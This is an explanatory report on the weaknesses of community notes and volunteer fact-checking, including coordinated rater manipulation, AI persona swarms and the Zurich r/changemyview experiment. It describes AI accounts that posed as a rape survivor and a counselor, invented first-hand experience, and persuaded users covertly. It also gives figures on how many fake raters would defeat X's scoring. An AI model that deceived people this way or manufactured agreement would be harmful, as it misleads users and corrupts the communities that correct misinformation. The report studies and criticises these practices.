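Errors that sound convincing are harder to catch. Li and colleagues warned that models trained to win approval may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. That risk applies to X's Community Writer, because X trained one of its two models on what raters had found helpful. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate, but X did not yet allow AI writers at that time. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited somewhat more reliable sources than people did, but they measured approval and source quality, not whether each note was true. Researchers could test accuracy by giving professional fact-checkers a random sample of published AI and human notes without revealing who wrote them.

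## Fake volunteers and manufactured agreement

Anyone can join most volunteer communities, which helps them grow but also lets in people who work for an influence operation. The risk is greatest when a community's output depends on how many people agree, because one operator can pose as many people. In simulations, coordinated raters could hide good crowdsourced notes and get poor ones published, but the simulations left out some of X's defenses. For four months, researchers secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit that argued with users and often changed their stated views, although the experiment had serious flaws. The larger fear, that AI personas will fill whole communities with false agreement, is still mostly a forecast.

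### Why fake votes do so much damage

A group's judgment can be more reliable than any one member's because independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is false, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Suppose one operator controls some of the votes and always casts them for the wrong answer. With 10 votes, the operator cuts the majority's success rate to about 81%. With 20 votes, it falls to about 33%, even though four in five voters are honest.

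The bridging algorithm resists manufactured agreement better than a majority vote, because it discounts agreement among accounts that usually rate alike. But if one operator makes its accounts look like opponents, the algorithm counts their agreement as if it came from people who really disagree.

### Hiding good notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested how easily raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Because nobody knows for certain which real notes deserved publication, they invented notes and raters, decided in advance how helpful each note was, and ran X's published code on the simulated ratings. They simulated more than 15,000 datasets, each typically containing 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings.

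Some simulated raters were saboteurs who rated most notes honestly but rejected those that deserved publication. The system broke down when saboteurs attacking every helpful note, without coordinating, made up about 12% of raters. Suppressing only the notes that leaned to one side took about 20% of raters. X's code then published about 1% of the targeted notes instead of 20%, while notes on the other side appeared as usual. Such a group could censor corrections of one side's posts while the program seemed to be working.

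Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes required saboteurs to make up between 5% and 19% of raters. Fewer were needed when the honest raters were polarized or mostly chose notes from one side.

X's code has a filter that ignores raters if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. In the simulations with uncoordinated saboteurs, the filter worked well when there were few of them. When they made up more than about 12% of raters, they changed so many outcomes that their ratings matched the results, and the filter stopped removing them.

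On X, 5% to 20% of the roughly 1.5 million raters would be 75,000 to 300,000 accounts, a very large operation. In a country or language with only 500 active raters, the same shares would be 25 to 100 accounts. New programs and smaller languages are therefore easier targets, which supports the Oversight Board's caution about countries with large disinformation networks.

The simulation may make the algorithm look worse than it is. Even without saboteurs, polarization or one-sided rating, 30% to 40% of helpful notes stayed hidden, and a similar share of the published notes did not meet the simulation's standard for helpfulness. Most of these errors probably involved notes close to that standard, because the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have appeared. But when saboteurs made up 25% of raters, the targeted notes that appeared were 55% less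 helpful than they should have been.

Suppression could also drive away volunteers. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that contributors whose notes never appear are less likely to keep writing. Of the people who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. There is no sign that manipulation caused the fall, but an operation that kept good notes hidden could add to it.

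### Getting poor notes published

An operator might also want a misleading note to appear under an accurate post. Since a published note roughly halves a post's later reposts, the volunteers' system would then reduce the spread of true information.

Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, measured this risk using real ratings up to January 2025. For notes less than two weeks old, whose status could still change, they calculated how many coordinated ratings would lift each note over the required score. Among those with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten coordinated ratings. The figure was 7.0% if the fake accounts could imitate only a narrower range of viewpoints.

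The weakness mainly affects notes with middling scores. At most 1% of notes in the lowest quarter of scores could pass with so few extra ratings, and none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could. Fake accounts would struggle to push through a note that makes a plainly absurd claim, but they might succeed with a plausible note that leaves out important context. The researchers found that fake accounts could use the same weakness to take down a published note. They ran all their tests in simulation, not on live notes.

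### X's defenses and real attempts

Both studies focus on the core of the scoring system. X also checks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and can discard their ratings. Another check recalculates scores without the most active raters. These defenses work best against repeated manipulation, because accounts that cooperate on many notes leave a pattern. Publishing a note also attracts more raters, who may vote a bad note back down, although some readers will already have seen it.

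X added another check because of Selvam and colleagues' work. Contributors usually choose which notes to rate, but X also asks some of them to rate particular notes. The system now recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X requested, and does not publish the note if this score differs too much from the original. Operators can't choose which accounts X will ask, so they need many more accounts. If X asked 1% of raters, an operator would need roughly 100 times as many.

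This is a convincing reply to the simplest version of the attack, but it comes from the company's own staff, and Selvam and colleagues do not report how many real attempts the check has blocked. Requiring more ratings as a defense would delay notes that already tend to arrive late, and stricter identity checks would exclude some genuine volunteers. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta's system has equivalent protections.

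There is some evidence that real raters misuse their votes. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating, and X presumably built its checks on co-rating because contributors had organized to influence notes. But neither study identifies an influence operation that got a note published or suppressed. X releases its ratings after two days, so researchers could search them for coordinated groups. They would find careless operators more easily than careful ones, whose accounts would look much like those of ordinary raters.

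### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

Most online communities have no formula for measuring agreement, so readers judge it from replies, likes and how often they see the same opinion. Synthetic consensus is the false appearance of independent agreement, produced by accounts under common control. Schroeder and colleagues argue in a January 2026 *Science* article that AI will make it much more convincing. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, so when many apparently unrelated accounts repeat a message, they may give it more weight than the evidence deserves. Some will then share the message themselves, so real accounts spread it alongside the fake ones.

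The researchers define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal, vary their wording, and adjust to people's reactions. A swarm can work across several platforms and needs little human supervision. Older bots copied text and posted on rigid schedules, so automated detectors and volunteer bot trackers look for accounts that behave too much alike. A swarm whose members wrote and behaved differently from one another would leave fewer of these signs.

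Personas could also stay in a community for months or years. Schroeder and colleagues think they could gradually change its language, its symbols and its members' sense of identity. Swarms could harass a politician or journalist with thousands of individually written messages that looked spontaneous. The target might withdraw from public life before investigators worked out that one operator was responsible.

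The article combines established facts with predictions:

| Subject | Evidence so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | AI changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies | Personas will shift opinion in real communities |
| Coordination | Developers have built AI agents with memory, planning and communication | One operator will run thousands of personas with little supervision |
| False agreement | Simple botnets repeat messages to make them look popular | Swarms will create apparent agreement across political divides |
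| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Swarms will erode trust in courts and electoral commissions |

The evidence supports the claim that the ingredients of a swarm exist, but the article does not document a swarm that meets its full definition. The researchers say that platform design, advertising markets and moderation will affect how large the harms become. They add that platforms have a commercial reason to intervene if too many users leave, though perhaps only as much as needed to keep people engaged.

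### The r/changemyview experiment

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers offers some direct evidence on AI personas in a real community, r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains that it ran semi-automated accounts in the forum from November 2024 to March 2025. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each selected post, and another model chose the best one. A researcher reviewed the replies for harmful content. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI, and compared the results with those of human commenters:

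| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI that also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on past comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The personal information made little difference. Training the AI to copy the style of the community's own successful comments roughly halved its success rate. All versions still did better than the average person, and the accounts collected more than 10,000 "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation.

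Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. They labeled the comments with a language model and had people check samples of the labels. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or background. In 65%, it appealed to first-hand experience that it could not have had. It disagreed with or corrected the other person in 93%, which suggests it was not just flattering people into agreement.

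### How the experiment came to light

The researchers, not users, exposed the accounts. They contacted the forum's volunteer moderators on March 17, 2025, as a planned disclosure step. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its response and told the community on April 26. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces their announcement, which says the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked.

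The team's draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, but this is weaker evidence of successful deception than it seems. Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications* quotes the team's plan to delete any AI comment that revealed how it was written and discard the post it answered. The forum's rules also seem to have discouraged users from accusing others of using AI, because the moderators had to clarify that users could discuss the fake accounts under the announcement.

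Reddit's staff did better than the forum's users. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts. Reddit said it had identified most of them before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had not known about the experiment. Apparently, removing the accounts one by one did not show Reddit that they belonged to the same project, or at least did not lead it to warn the moderators.

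### Doubts about the results

The team left out posts that users later deleted, which cut its sample from 1,061 posts to 478. People may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly, so the remaining posts could make the AI look more persuasive than it was. But even if none of the 583 missing posts had produced a delta, the overall success rate would be about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate, assuming the three groups were of similar size. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments.

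It is harder to rule out that the AI succeeded partly because it lied. Human commenters usually can't win an argument by citing experience as a trauma counselor that they don't have. The team tested no version in which the AI was honest about itself, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the AI's arguments from the effect of its invented credentials.

Nobody verified that the accounts awarding deltas belonged to humans, either, and Alpert and Adams point out that the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI accounts. A delta also records what someone says in a forum for people willing to change their minds, and the team did not check whether the new opinions lasted. The draft never went through peer review because the researchers decided not to publish it.

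Some later research avoids these problems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which consenting participants talked to either an AI or a person without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than expert humans. This makes the Zurich team's general finding more plausible, but the new result applies to people who have agreed to a conversation.

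Covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use may be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 participants who used a custom-built chatbot. For some, it quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure relative to how much people's views vary), compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people. Measured as support for a specific policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

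The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the participants who had the persuasive chatbot never discussed the subject with it. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be 0.034 ÷ 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations for them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. AI personas in a forum face less of this problem because they can look for threads where people are already discussing the subject. People on r/changemyview even ask for opposing arguments, so the forum was an unusually favorable place for AI persuasion, and the results there probably overstate what the same accounts could do elsewhere. But Velez and colleagues did not test many personas agreeing with one another, the situation that most worries Schroeder and colleagues.

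### Objections to the ethics

The researchers experimented on people without their consent, in a forum that bans undisclosed AI content. Their accounts posed as a rape survivor, a counselor for abuse victims and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published a prompt used to make a language model infer users' personal characteristics from their posts. The prompt included a false statement that the users had given informed consent.

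The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The moderators say that the researchers switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

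The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also argued malicious actors could already do the same thing. The university initially judged the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. After the backlash, the researchers apologized and said they would stop using the data.

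As an alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI's study of AI persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and so did not need to deceive users. That method would have avoided most of the harm, but it could not have shown whether covert accounts could operate in a live community.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to humans, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. This concern extends beyond research ethics, and it arose from just 34 accounts in a forum of almost four million users.

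### Groups that anyone can imitate

The Zurich accounts had to win arguments one at a time. Passing as a member of a group like NAFO is easier, because anyone can copy its cartoon dog and a language model can pick up its slogans from public posts. An impostor who wants to discredit the group only has to look like a real member while making threats.

An infiltrator could also do less visible damage. A popular fake member could start quarrels over fundraising or tactics, or direct hundreds of volunteers to mock an obscure propaganda account and so give that account an audience. Both are plausible risks rather than documented cases.

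To gain trust, though, fake volunteers have to help the real ones before acting against them. A persona in a pro-Ukrainian group has to post pro-Ukrainian material, and a fake rater on X has to give many reasonable ratings before its votes count for much. AI makes this preparation easier, because a program can do months of routine posting that would bore a human agent.

Suspicion about fake members would harm some volunteer groups more than others. NAFO's mass replies are meant to show how many people reject a claim, so they lose their value if readers suspect that most of the accounts are AI, even if every member is genuine. An operator could therefore gain from letting people discover a few fake members. Schroeder and colleagues expect some operators to welcome exposure because it spreads doubt about everyone else.

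Readers can check the work of a debunker who publishes sources or evidence, so they don't need to trust the person as much. Cofacts, the Taiwanese rumor-checking service, is still vulnerable because it has relied on a few accounts for most of its replies. One impostor who became a trusted regular would matter more there than a crowd of fake newcomers.

Better detection could also hurt real volunteers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns often come in sudden bursts, which makes them hard to distinguish from coordinated AI accounts. Operators could train swarms to imitate those bursts. A detector strict enough to catch the swarm might then also flag NAFO.

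Schroeder and colleagues doubt that volunteers could counter AI personas with their own, because social media rewards outrage and honest groups cannot use impersonation or emotional manipulation. They also warn that large numbers of defensive AI agents could drown out human voices. RT claims that NAFO is a bot army, and using fake members would make that true.

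## Platform rules and tools that help volunteers

Platforms write the rules that volunteers work under, so they could fix several weaknesses in crowdsourced notes. The best-tested proposal would let X publish about 39% more notes and decide on many sooner, but it was tested on old ratings, not live notes. Matching software handles exact copies of a fake well but AI variants badly. Stronger checks on raters would make manipulation harder, but some would put volunteers' anonymity at risk. Meta wants notes to replace professional fact-checkers, which its own Oversight Board has advised against.

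### The precedent rule

On X, a well-liked note can wait hours to be published because its score rises only as ratings accumulate. Laprevotte proposes comparing each note with X's past decisions instead. Under this proposal, X should publish a note if it has already published several with weaker ratings, which serve as precedents.

The comparison uses eight measures, which are these four taken separately for each side of the main line of disagreement:

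| Measure | How the program calculates it | Stronger if |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Total by which ratings exceed what each rater usually gives | Higher |
| Opposition | Total by which ratings fall short of what each rater usually gives | Lower |
| Number of ratings | Simple count | Higher |
| Ratings from committed partisans | Count of raters whose viewpoint score is at least 0.35 from the middle | Higher |

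A helpful rating adds 1 minus the rater's average rating to a note's support, so someone who averages 0.7 adds 0.3 and someone who averages 0.5 adds 0.5. A cap limits how much any one rating can add.

X would publish a note that meets four conditions:

1. On all eight measures, it is at least as strong as each of five notes that X published earlier.
2. No note that X rejected is at least as strong as it on all eight.
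3. Its total support is at least 3.0, or about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if one more rater opposed it as strongly as the cap allows.

A note that only one side likes will usually fail, because few published notes had so little support from the other side.

Laprevotte replayed the ratings of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, with older notes as precedents. X had published 91,670 of them. The rule would have published 105,019, including 69,074 (75.4%) of those X published and 35,945 that X did not. If X had added the rule to its present system, it would have published 39.2% more notes.

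Laprevotte judged the quality of the added notes using ratings from contributors whom X had picked at random, who are less biased than people who choose what to rate. These raters approved of the added notes 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes. Lowering the required note score from 0.40 to 0.31 would have added about as many notes, but the notes that only this method added had an approval rate 3.4 percentage points lower than those that only the precedent rule added. A looser version of X's newer second scorer did 2.1 points better than the rule on the same kind of comparison, so X might get much of the benefit by adjusting a system it already has.

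For notes that both systems published, the rule reached a decision first 68.7% of the time, even after allowing for X's processing delays. The median lead was 0.9 hours, but the average was 9.3 hours because X takes very long to decide on some notes.

The typical gain in speed would prevent few reposts. By Renault and colleagues' figures, a post goes from 50% to 80% of its eventual reposts between its fifth and sixteenth hours, or about 2.7 percentage points an hour. A note that appeared 0.9 hours earlier in that period would appear before another 2.5% of the reposts, and halving those would cut the post's total by a little over 1%. The added notes may prevent more. If each one went to a post that would otherwise have none, the estimated cut in reposts across all posts with a proposed note would rise from 1.6% to about 2.2%.

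### What the replay cannot show

The replay used ratings that people gave while X's own system was deciding which notes to show. Publishing a note changes who sees it. Supporters of the post's author may vote the note down, or other readers may approve of it, and the old ratings cannot show which would happen.

Opinions on many of the added notes were still changing. Of those the rule would have published before X locked their status, 34.1% no longer qualified by the time X did so. X could keep checking the added notes and withdraw those that stopped qualifying, as it does with the notes it already publishes. That would leave 22,351 added notes, with 91.0% approval, but readers would have seen thousands of notes that were later withdrawn.

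A replay also cannot show whether volunteers would rate more if they saw more notes go public, or how operators would adapt. The random raters judged whether notes were helpful, which is not the same as checking that they were true.

Platforms can also notify people who saw a post before its note appeared. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta notifies users who reposted or commented on a post, or who requested a note on it. X also notifies people who interacted with a post that received a note. Lloyd and colleagues found no platform that documented notifying everyone who had only seen such a post, although those people are usually the largest group.

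### Finding more ratings

The precedent rule would not help notes with only three or four ratings, which still need more people to rate them. The notes it added had a median of 50 ratings, slightly fewer than the 57 for X's published notes.

Platforms can direct volunteers to such notes. Meta gives its contributors a feed of undecided notes, ranked mainly by how recent they are and how many people have viewed the post. This ranking suits the goal of cutting reach, since a note on a popular post can affect more viewers. But Meta also shows contributors fewer of the posts that its software flags as possible rule violations, even before anyone has reviewed them. The Oversight Board points out that these may be the posts that most need a note.

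Platforms can also let more people rate notes. Engadget reported that in 2025 Meta tested letting anyone who sees a note mark it as helpful or not. However, the bridging algorithm cannot place new raters on the line of disagreement until they have rated several notes, and opening up rating makes it easier for an operator's accounts to take part.

Paying raters might help get dull or difficult notes rated. In a submission to the Board, DiResta and Mantzarlis described writing and rating notes as unpaid "data labor" that benefits platforms, and warned that journalists, experts and marginalized communities could do a disproportionate share of it. But pay would also attract people who rate notes without reading them, and it would give anyone running fake raters an income.

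### Exact copies and AI variants

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a note applies to one post. If 500 pages upload the same fake video, volunteers have to write and approve 500 notes. By contrast, Mündges (2026) explains in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that once a fact-checker has debunked a claim, Meta's software finds copies and labels them automatically.

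Mündges compares the 50,000 notes that Meta counted in the United States in a year and a half with the 49,340,000 items that carried fact-checking labels in the EU in 2025. One fact-check can be applied to many copies of the same claim. If each check covered 1,000 copies, about 49,000 checks would account for all the labels, which is close to the number of notes. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of matching checks to copies than for the productivity of fact-checkers.

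Matching software reduces each picture to a short fingerprint. One simple method shrinks the picture to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than the average. If two fingerprints differ in, for example, eight or fewer of the 64 squares, the software treats the pictures as the same. A compressed or resized copy might differ in two or three squares, while an unrelated picture differs in about 32. For video, the software can compare a series of frames.

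With this method, a single note could cover every copy of a fake video, so Laprevotte's rule or any other improvement in speed would apply to all the copies at once. But the note has to be about the video, not one post's caption. "This footage shows a 2021 arrest in Gdansk" suits every misleading use of the clip, whereas a note about a particular beauty salon would make no sense on a post that used the clip for a different story.

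AI variants defeat this kind of matching. A video that tells the same story with another newsreader, background and language may differ from the original as much as an unrelated video does. Allowing more differences between fingerprints would catch some variants, but it would also put notes on unrelated pictures.

Software can compare what posts claim instead of how they look. The program that Zhao and Naaman used on Taiwanese rumors missed about a quarter of the real matches, even though people had not written those rumors to avoid detection. An operator who tried to avoid detection could probably hide more. The software would also have to distinguish posts that repeat a claim from posts that mock or debunk it. Some variants, such as the accusations against different German candidates, are separate claims that each need a note.

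Other gaps come from rules about where notes can appear. Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) limits notes to public posts that nobody has paid to promote, so an operation can avoid them by buying advertisements. Mündges writes that users outside the United States do not see Meta's American notes, and Meta discourages fact-checkers in other countries from labeling foreign publishers' posts. A false story from an American page can therefore circulate in Europe without a note or a label, which would help an operation posing as an American news site.

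### Catching raters who act together

A platform can look for pairs of accounts that rate the same notes more often than chance would predict. If two people each rated 100 of 1,000,000 notes at random, they would share 0.01 notes on average (100 × 100 ÷ 1,000,000), so 30 shared notes would be extremely suspicious. But volunteers tend to rate notes on popular posts. If both people chose from the same 2,000 notes, they would share five on average, and friends who follow the same accounts would share more. An operator with many accounts can also avoid the test by using different accounts each time.

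Meta told the Board that it monitors contributors' behavior for manipulation and had found none so far. It admits applicants from its waitlist gradually and at random, so an operator cannot be sure of getting many accounts in at once. The Board was not convinced that these safeguards match the threat, especially as AI makes accounts easier to create and manage. Meta locks a note's status two weeks after publication, so coordinated raters have until then to vote a visible note down.

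Another defense is to give more weight to reliable raters. Laprevotte cites a 2026 proposal by Mohak Goyal and colleagues that adds a quality value for each rater to X's formula, so that it needs fewer ratings and resists manipulation better. For example, 20 established raters with a weight of 0.9 would count for 18 votes, while 20 new fake accounts with a weight of 0.1 would count for two. But the fake accounts could earn the same weight as the established raters by first rating honestly for a few months. A system that measures quality by agreement with past results can also penalize honest people who often disagree with the majority.

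Publishing notes faster can also make some kinds of manipulation easier. Laprevotte simulated groups of established accounts that tried to get an undecided note published or a published one removed. In the last column, a note must also be able to pass without one of its supporting ratings:

| Goal | Accounts | Success with X's main formula | With the precedent rule added | With the stricter version |
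|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish an undecided note | 1 | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| | 5 | 4.0% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| | 20 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Remove a published note | 1 | 24.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| | 5 | 66.4% | 52.5% | 55.9% |
| | 20 | 92.6% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

The rule makes it harder for a few accounts to remove notes but easier for them to publish bad ones. The stricter version reduces the risk of bad notes, but it adds only 19,927 notes instead of 35,945 and cuts the median lead to about ten minutes. Neither version makes much difference against 20 accounts. The simulation covered X's main formula but not its separate checks for accounts that rate together, so attackers' real success rates are probably lower.

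### Proof that a rater is a person

All these defenses would be stronger if each person could have only one account. A phone number is weak proof that an account belongs to a unique person, because an operator can obtain many numbers. Meta accepts either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, but two-factor authentication shows only that someone controls the account. An identity document or a scan of a person's face or eyes could provide stronger proof.

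Requiring a real person behind each account would sharply raise an operator's costs. Suppose an operator needs the 25 to 100 accounts that could suppress notes in a country with 500 active raters. If each account needs only a verified phone number, at $2 each, the operator would pay $50 to $200. If the operator had to pay a real person $100 to lend an identity for each account, the total would be $2,500 to $10,000. These prices are invented, but they show why such a check would deter a hobbyist more than a government. Dark Clark's operators, for example, already had unwitting local employees.

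Identity checks conflict with anonymity, which volunteers rely on for their safety. A government could use a list linking contributors to passports to find out who had corrected its officials. Cryptography can reduce this risk. An independent body checks that someone is a real person and issues a digital credential. The platform can then confirm that the credential is valid and hasn't been used there before, without learning whose it is. But the independent body still knows who applied, people without documents may be unable to join, and a volunteer can still lend a credential to an AI program.

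Volunteers can be exposed even without identity checks. The Oversight Board warns that a government might infer a contributor's identity or politics from the pattern of their notes and ratings. Meta stores contributor accounts separately from user profiles, but it did not give the Board enough technical detail to judge whether that is sufficient. Before a platform demands stronger proof from raters, it should be able to show that this separation holds up against a determined state.

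### Open data and code

Most of what researchers know about notes depends on X's decision to publish its code and ratings. Lloyd and colleagues reviewed 56 studies of the program and found that all 24 that measured its impact used X's data, as did 15 of the 16 on contributors' behavior. The precedent rule and the studies of manipulation would have been impossible if X had not published this material.

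Meta has not released its notes, so outsiders cannot check what its figures count. In September 2026 it announced 1.4 million contributors, who had "produced" more than 50,000 notes. Mündges takes these to be published notes, which would mean that the number had grown from about 900 a year earlier. If Meta was counting proposed notes, as it had in 2025, the total had little more than tripled from 15,000.

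The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish at least what X does, including the text of every note, its ratings, its status history and users' requests for notes. View counts over time and records of the accounts that platforms remove would also help researchers study influence operations, since they cannot tell from note data alone how far an operation's posts spread. Volunteers who trace fake accounts also need access to ordinary posts. Antibot4Navalny, for example, lost its automated detectors when Twitter ended free access.

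Publishing code and rating data creates two risks. Operators can study the same code as researchers and rehearse an attack before they try it, and a contributor's complete rating history can reveal political opinions even under a pseudonym. X delays the release of ratings by two days, which makes it harder to follow a vote as it happens but does not remove either risk. Platforms could share the sensitive data only with vetted researchers and publish the rest, but volunteers without a university affiliation would then see less.

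### Reach and payments

Under Meta's fact-checking program, a "false" rating reduced how many people saw a post, but a published note does not reduce a post's reach or affect its author's earnings. Lloyd and colleagues report that X, TikTok and YouTube also say they do not rank noted posts lower.

Reducing the distribution of noted posts could have a large effect. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, a note cut later views by 13.5% and total views by 5.5%, so about 41% of views came after the note appeared. If the platform halved those later views, the total would fall by about 20%. But this would give bad actors more reason to manipulate notes, since a false note could then reduce the reach of an accurate post. Volunteers' notes would also penalize speech instead of only adding context. The Oversight Board considers Meta's choice not to demote noted posts appropriate for protecting expression.

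Payments are a narrower target for platform rules. Platforms that share advertising income with popular accounts can end up paying for bot views. Suppose a page of AI-made stories costs $300 a month to run and earns $1 for every 1,000 views. If it gets 500,000 views a month, 300,000 of them from bots, it makes a $200 profit. If the platform paid only for the 200,000 real views, the page would lose $100 a month and its owner would probably close it.

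Not paying accounts for fake views could reduce commercial spam, such as the hundreds of pages that Mündges says automatically post fabricated stories about politicians and celebrities. Volunteers would then have more time for other posts. The policy would not stop a government that isn't seeking a profit, and platforms would have difficulty telling bots from people. It is safer to deduct only the fake views than to withhold all of an account's income, which would let anyone ruin a rival by sending bots to the rival's posts.

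### When the Oversight Board would withhold notes

In its opinion of March 26, 2026, the Board neither endorsed nor opposed taking notes beyond the United States. Meta had asked it which countries to leave out, and it listed seven conditions:

| Condition | Advice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repressive government and weak civil society | Leave out until Meta proves that contributors' identities are safe | Retaliation against volunteers |
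| Crisis or protracted conflict | Do not introduce | Late notes, manipulation by armed groups, and notes that could lead to violence |
| History of large disinformation networks | Leave out at first | Fake contributors who manufacture agreement |
| High-risk elections | Do not introduce before or during the vote if safeguards are inadequate | Misleading notes at a critical moment |
| Languages that Meta cannot support | Delay | Too few raters, and "helpful" may mean different things |
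| Divisions that do not fit on one line | Extreme caution | Majorities that agree at a minority's expense |
| Persistent obstacles to internet access | Leave out | A narrow, unrepresentative group of raters |

The Board gave more weight to cases where notes could cause harm than to cases where they would fail to prevent it. It also considered the counterargument that notes might let people in a repressive country challenge official stories that local media cannot question, if those people stay anonymous.

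The Board had serious doubts about notes as Meta's main answer to misinformation, because few appear, they appear late, and they depend on reliable sources that others must produce. Meta had given it only some figures, in confidence, so the Board judged Meta's system largely from research about X and did not assess how well notes work in the United States. Meta also told the Board that it had no plan to adapt or suspend notes during a crisis.

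The Board's opinion is not binding, as Just Security's *The Meta Oversight Board's Advisory Opinion on Global Community Notes Rollout* points out. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta said it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation to report regularly on its criteria for each country. It promised updates and said it would consider the Board's factors, possibly in a risk matrix, but did not commit to leaving any country out of the rollout.

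### The Latin American test

Three months later Meta began its test in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. Contributors can write notes, but the public does not see them, and professional fact-checking continues for now.

Some of the countries meet the Board's conditions for withholding notes. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes the International Fact-Checking Network on the detention of dissidents in Nicaragua, documented disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and long instability in Venezuela. In a statement on September 10, the Oversight Board (2026) agreed that its risk factors existed in some of the test countries. It welcomed the decision to test first but said it had not received Meta's first report on its criteria. It also asked for data on the American program before any expansion.

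Unpublished notes cannot mislead the public, so the test avoids most of the harms on the Board's list. Volunteers are still at risk, because contributors in a repressive country are already creating records of what they wrote. Mündges objects that Meta has not said what number of notes, speed or coverage would count as success, or what result would lead it to keep the fact-checkers.

### Replacing fact-checkers or working with them

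Meta's main argument for replacing fact-checkers with Community Notes is that it expects notes to be less biased, because more people with more perspectives take part (*Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads*, 2025). Contributors can also propose notes on opinions and politicians' speech, both of which Meta's fact-checking program exempted. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes appeared on politicians' posts during the 2026 midterms, the first nationwide American vote since the change.

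The Oversight Board found in an earlier opinion that professional fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues. Meta says it now adds notes to twice as many US posts on a given day as fact-checkers used to label, and that more than 200 million people in the US saw a note in July 2026.

These figures do not show whether notes reach the same false claims. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its program is newer than X's and needs time. AFP's choices do not cover every harmful post, but they are a reasonable sample of what professionals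 thought worth checking.

According to Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*, part of the difference is that fact-checkers consider how harmful a claim is when they choose what to check, while note writers choose whatever interests them. Meta also has less public support than its argument about bias implies. In a survey of nearly 1,000 Americans cited by Just Security, 83%, including 63% of Republicans, favored warning labels on posts that independent fact-checkers had identified as false.

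Fact-checkers mostly want both notes and professional fact-checking. LatamChequea (2025), a network of 48 organizations in 21 countries, welcomed notes as a complement to fact-checking but not a substitute for it. EFCSN (2026), a European network of fact-checking organizations, called for a hybrid model after the Board's opinion. The case for combining them is strong because notes depend on fact-checkers' work. The Board has since urged Meta not to treat the existence or success of notes as a reason to end fact-checking.

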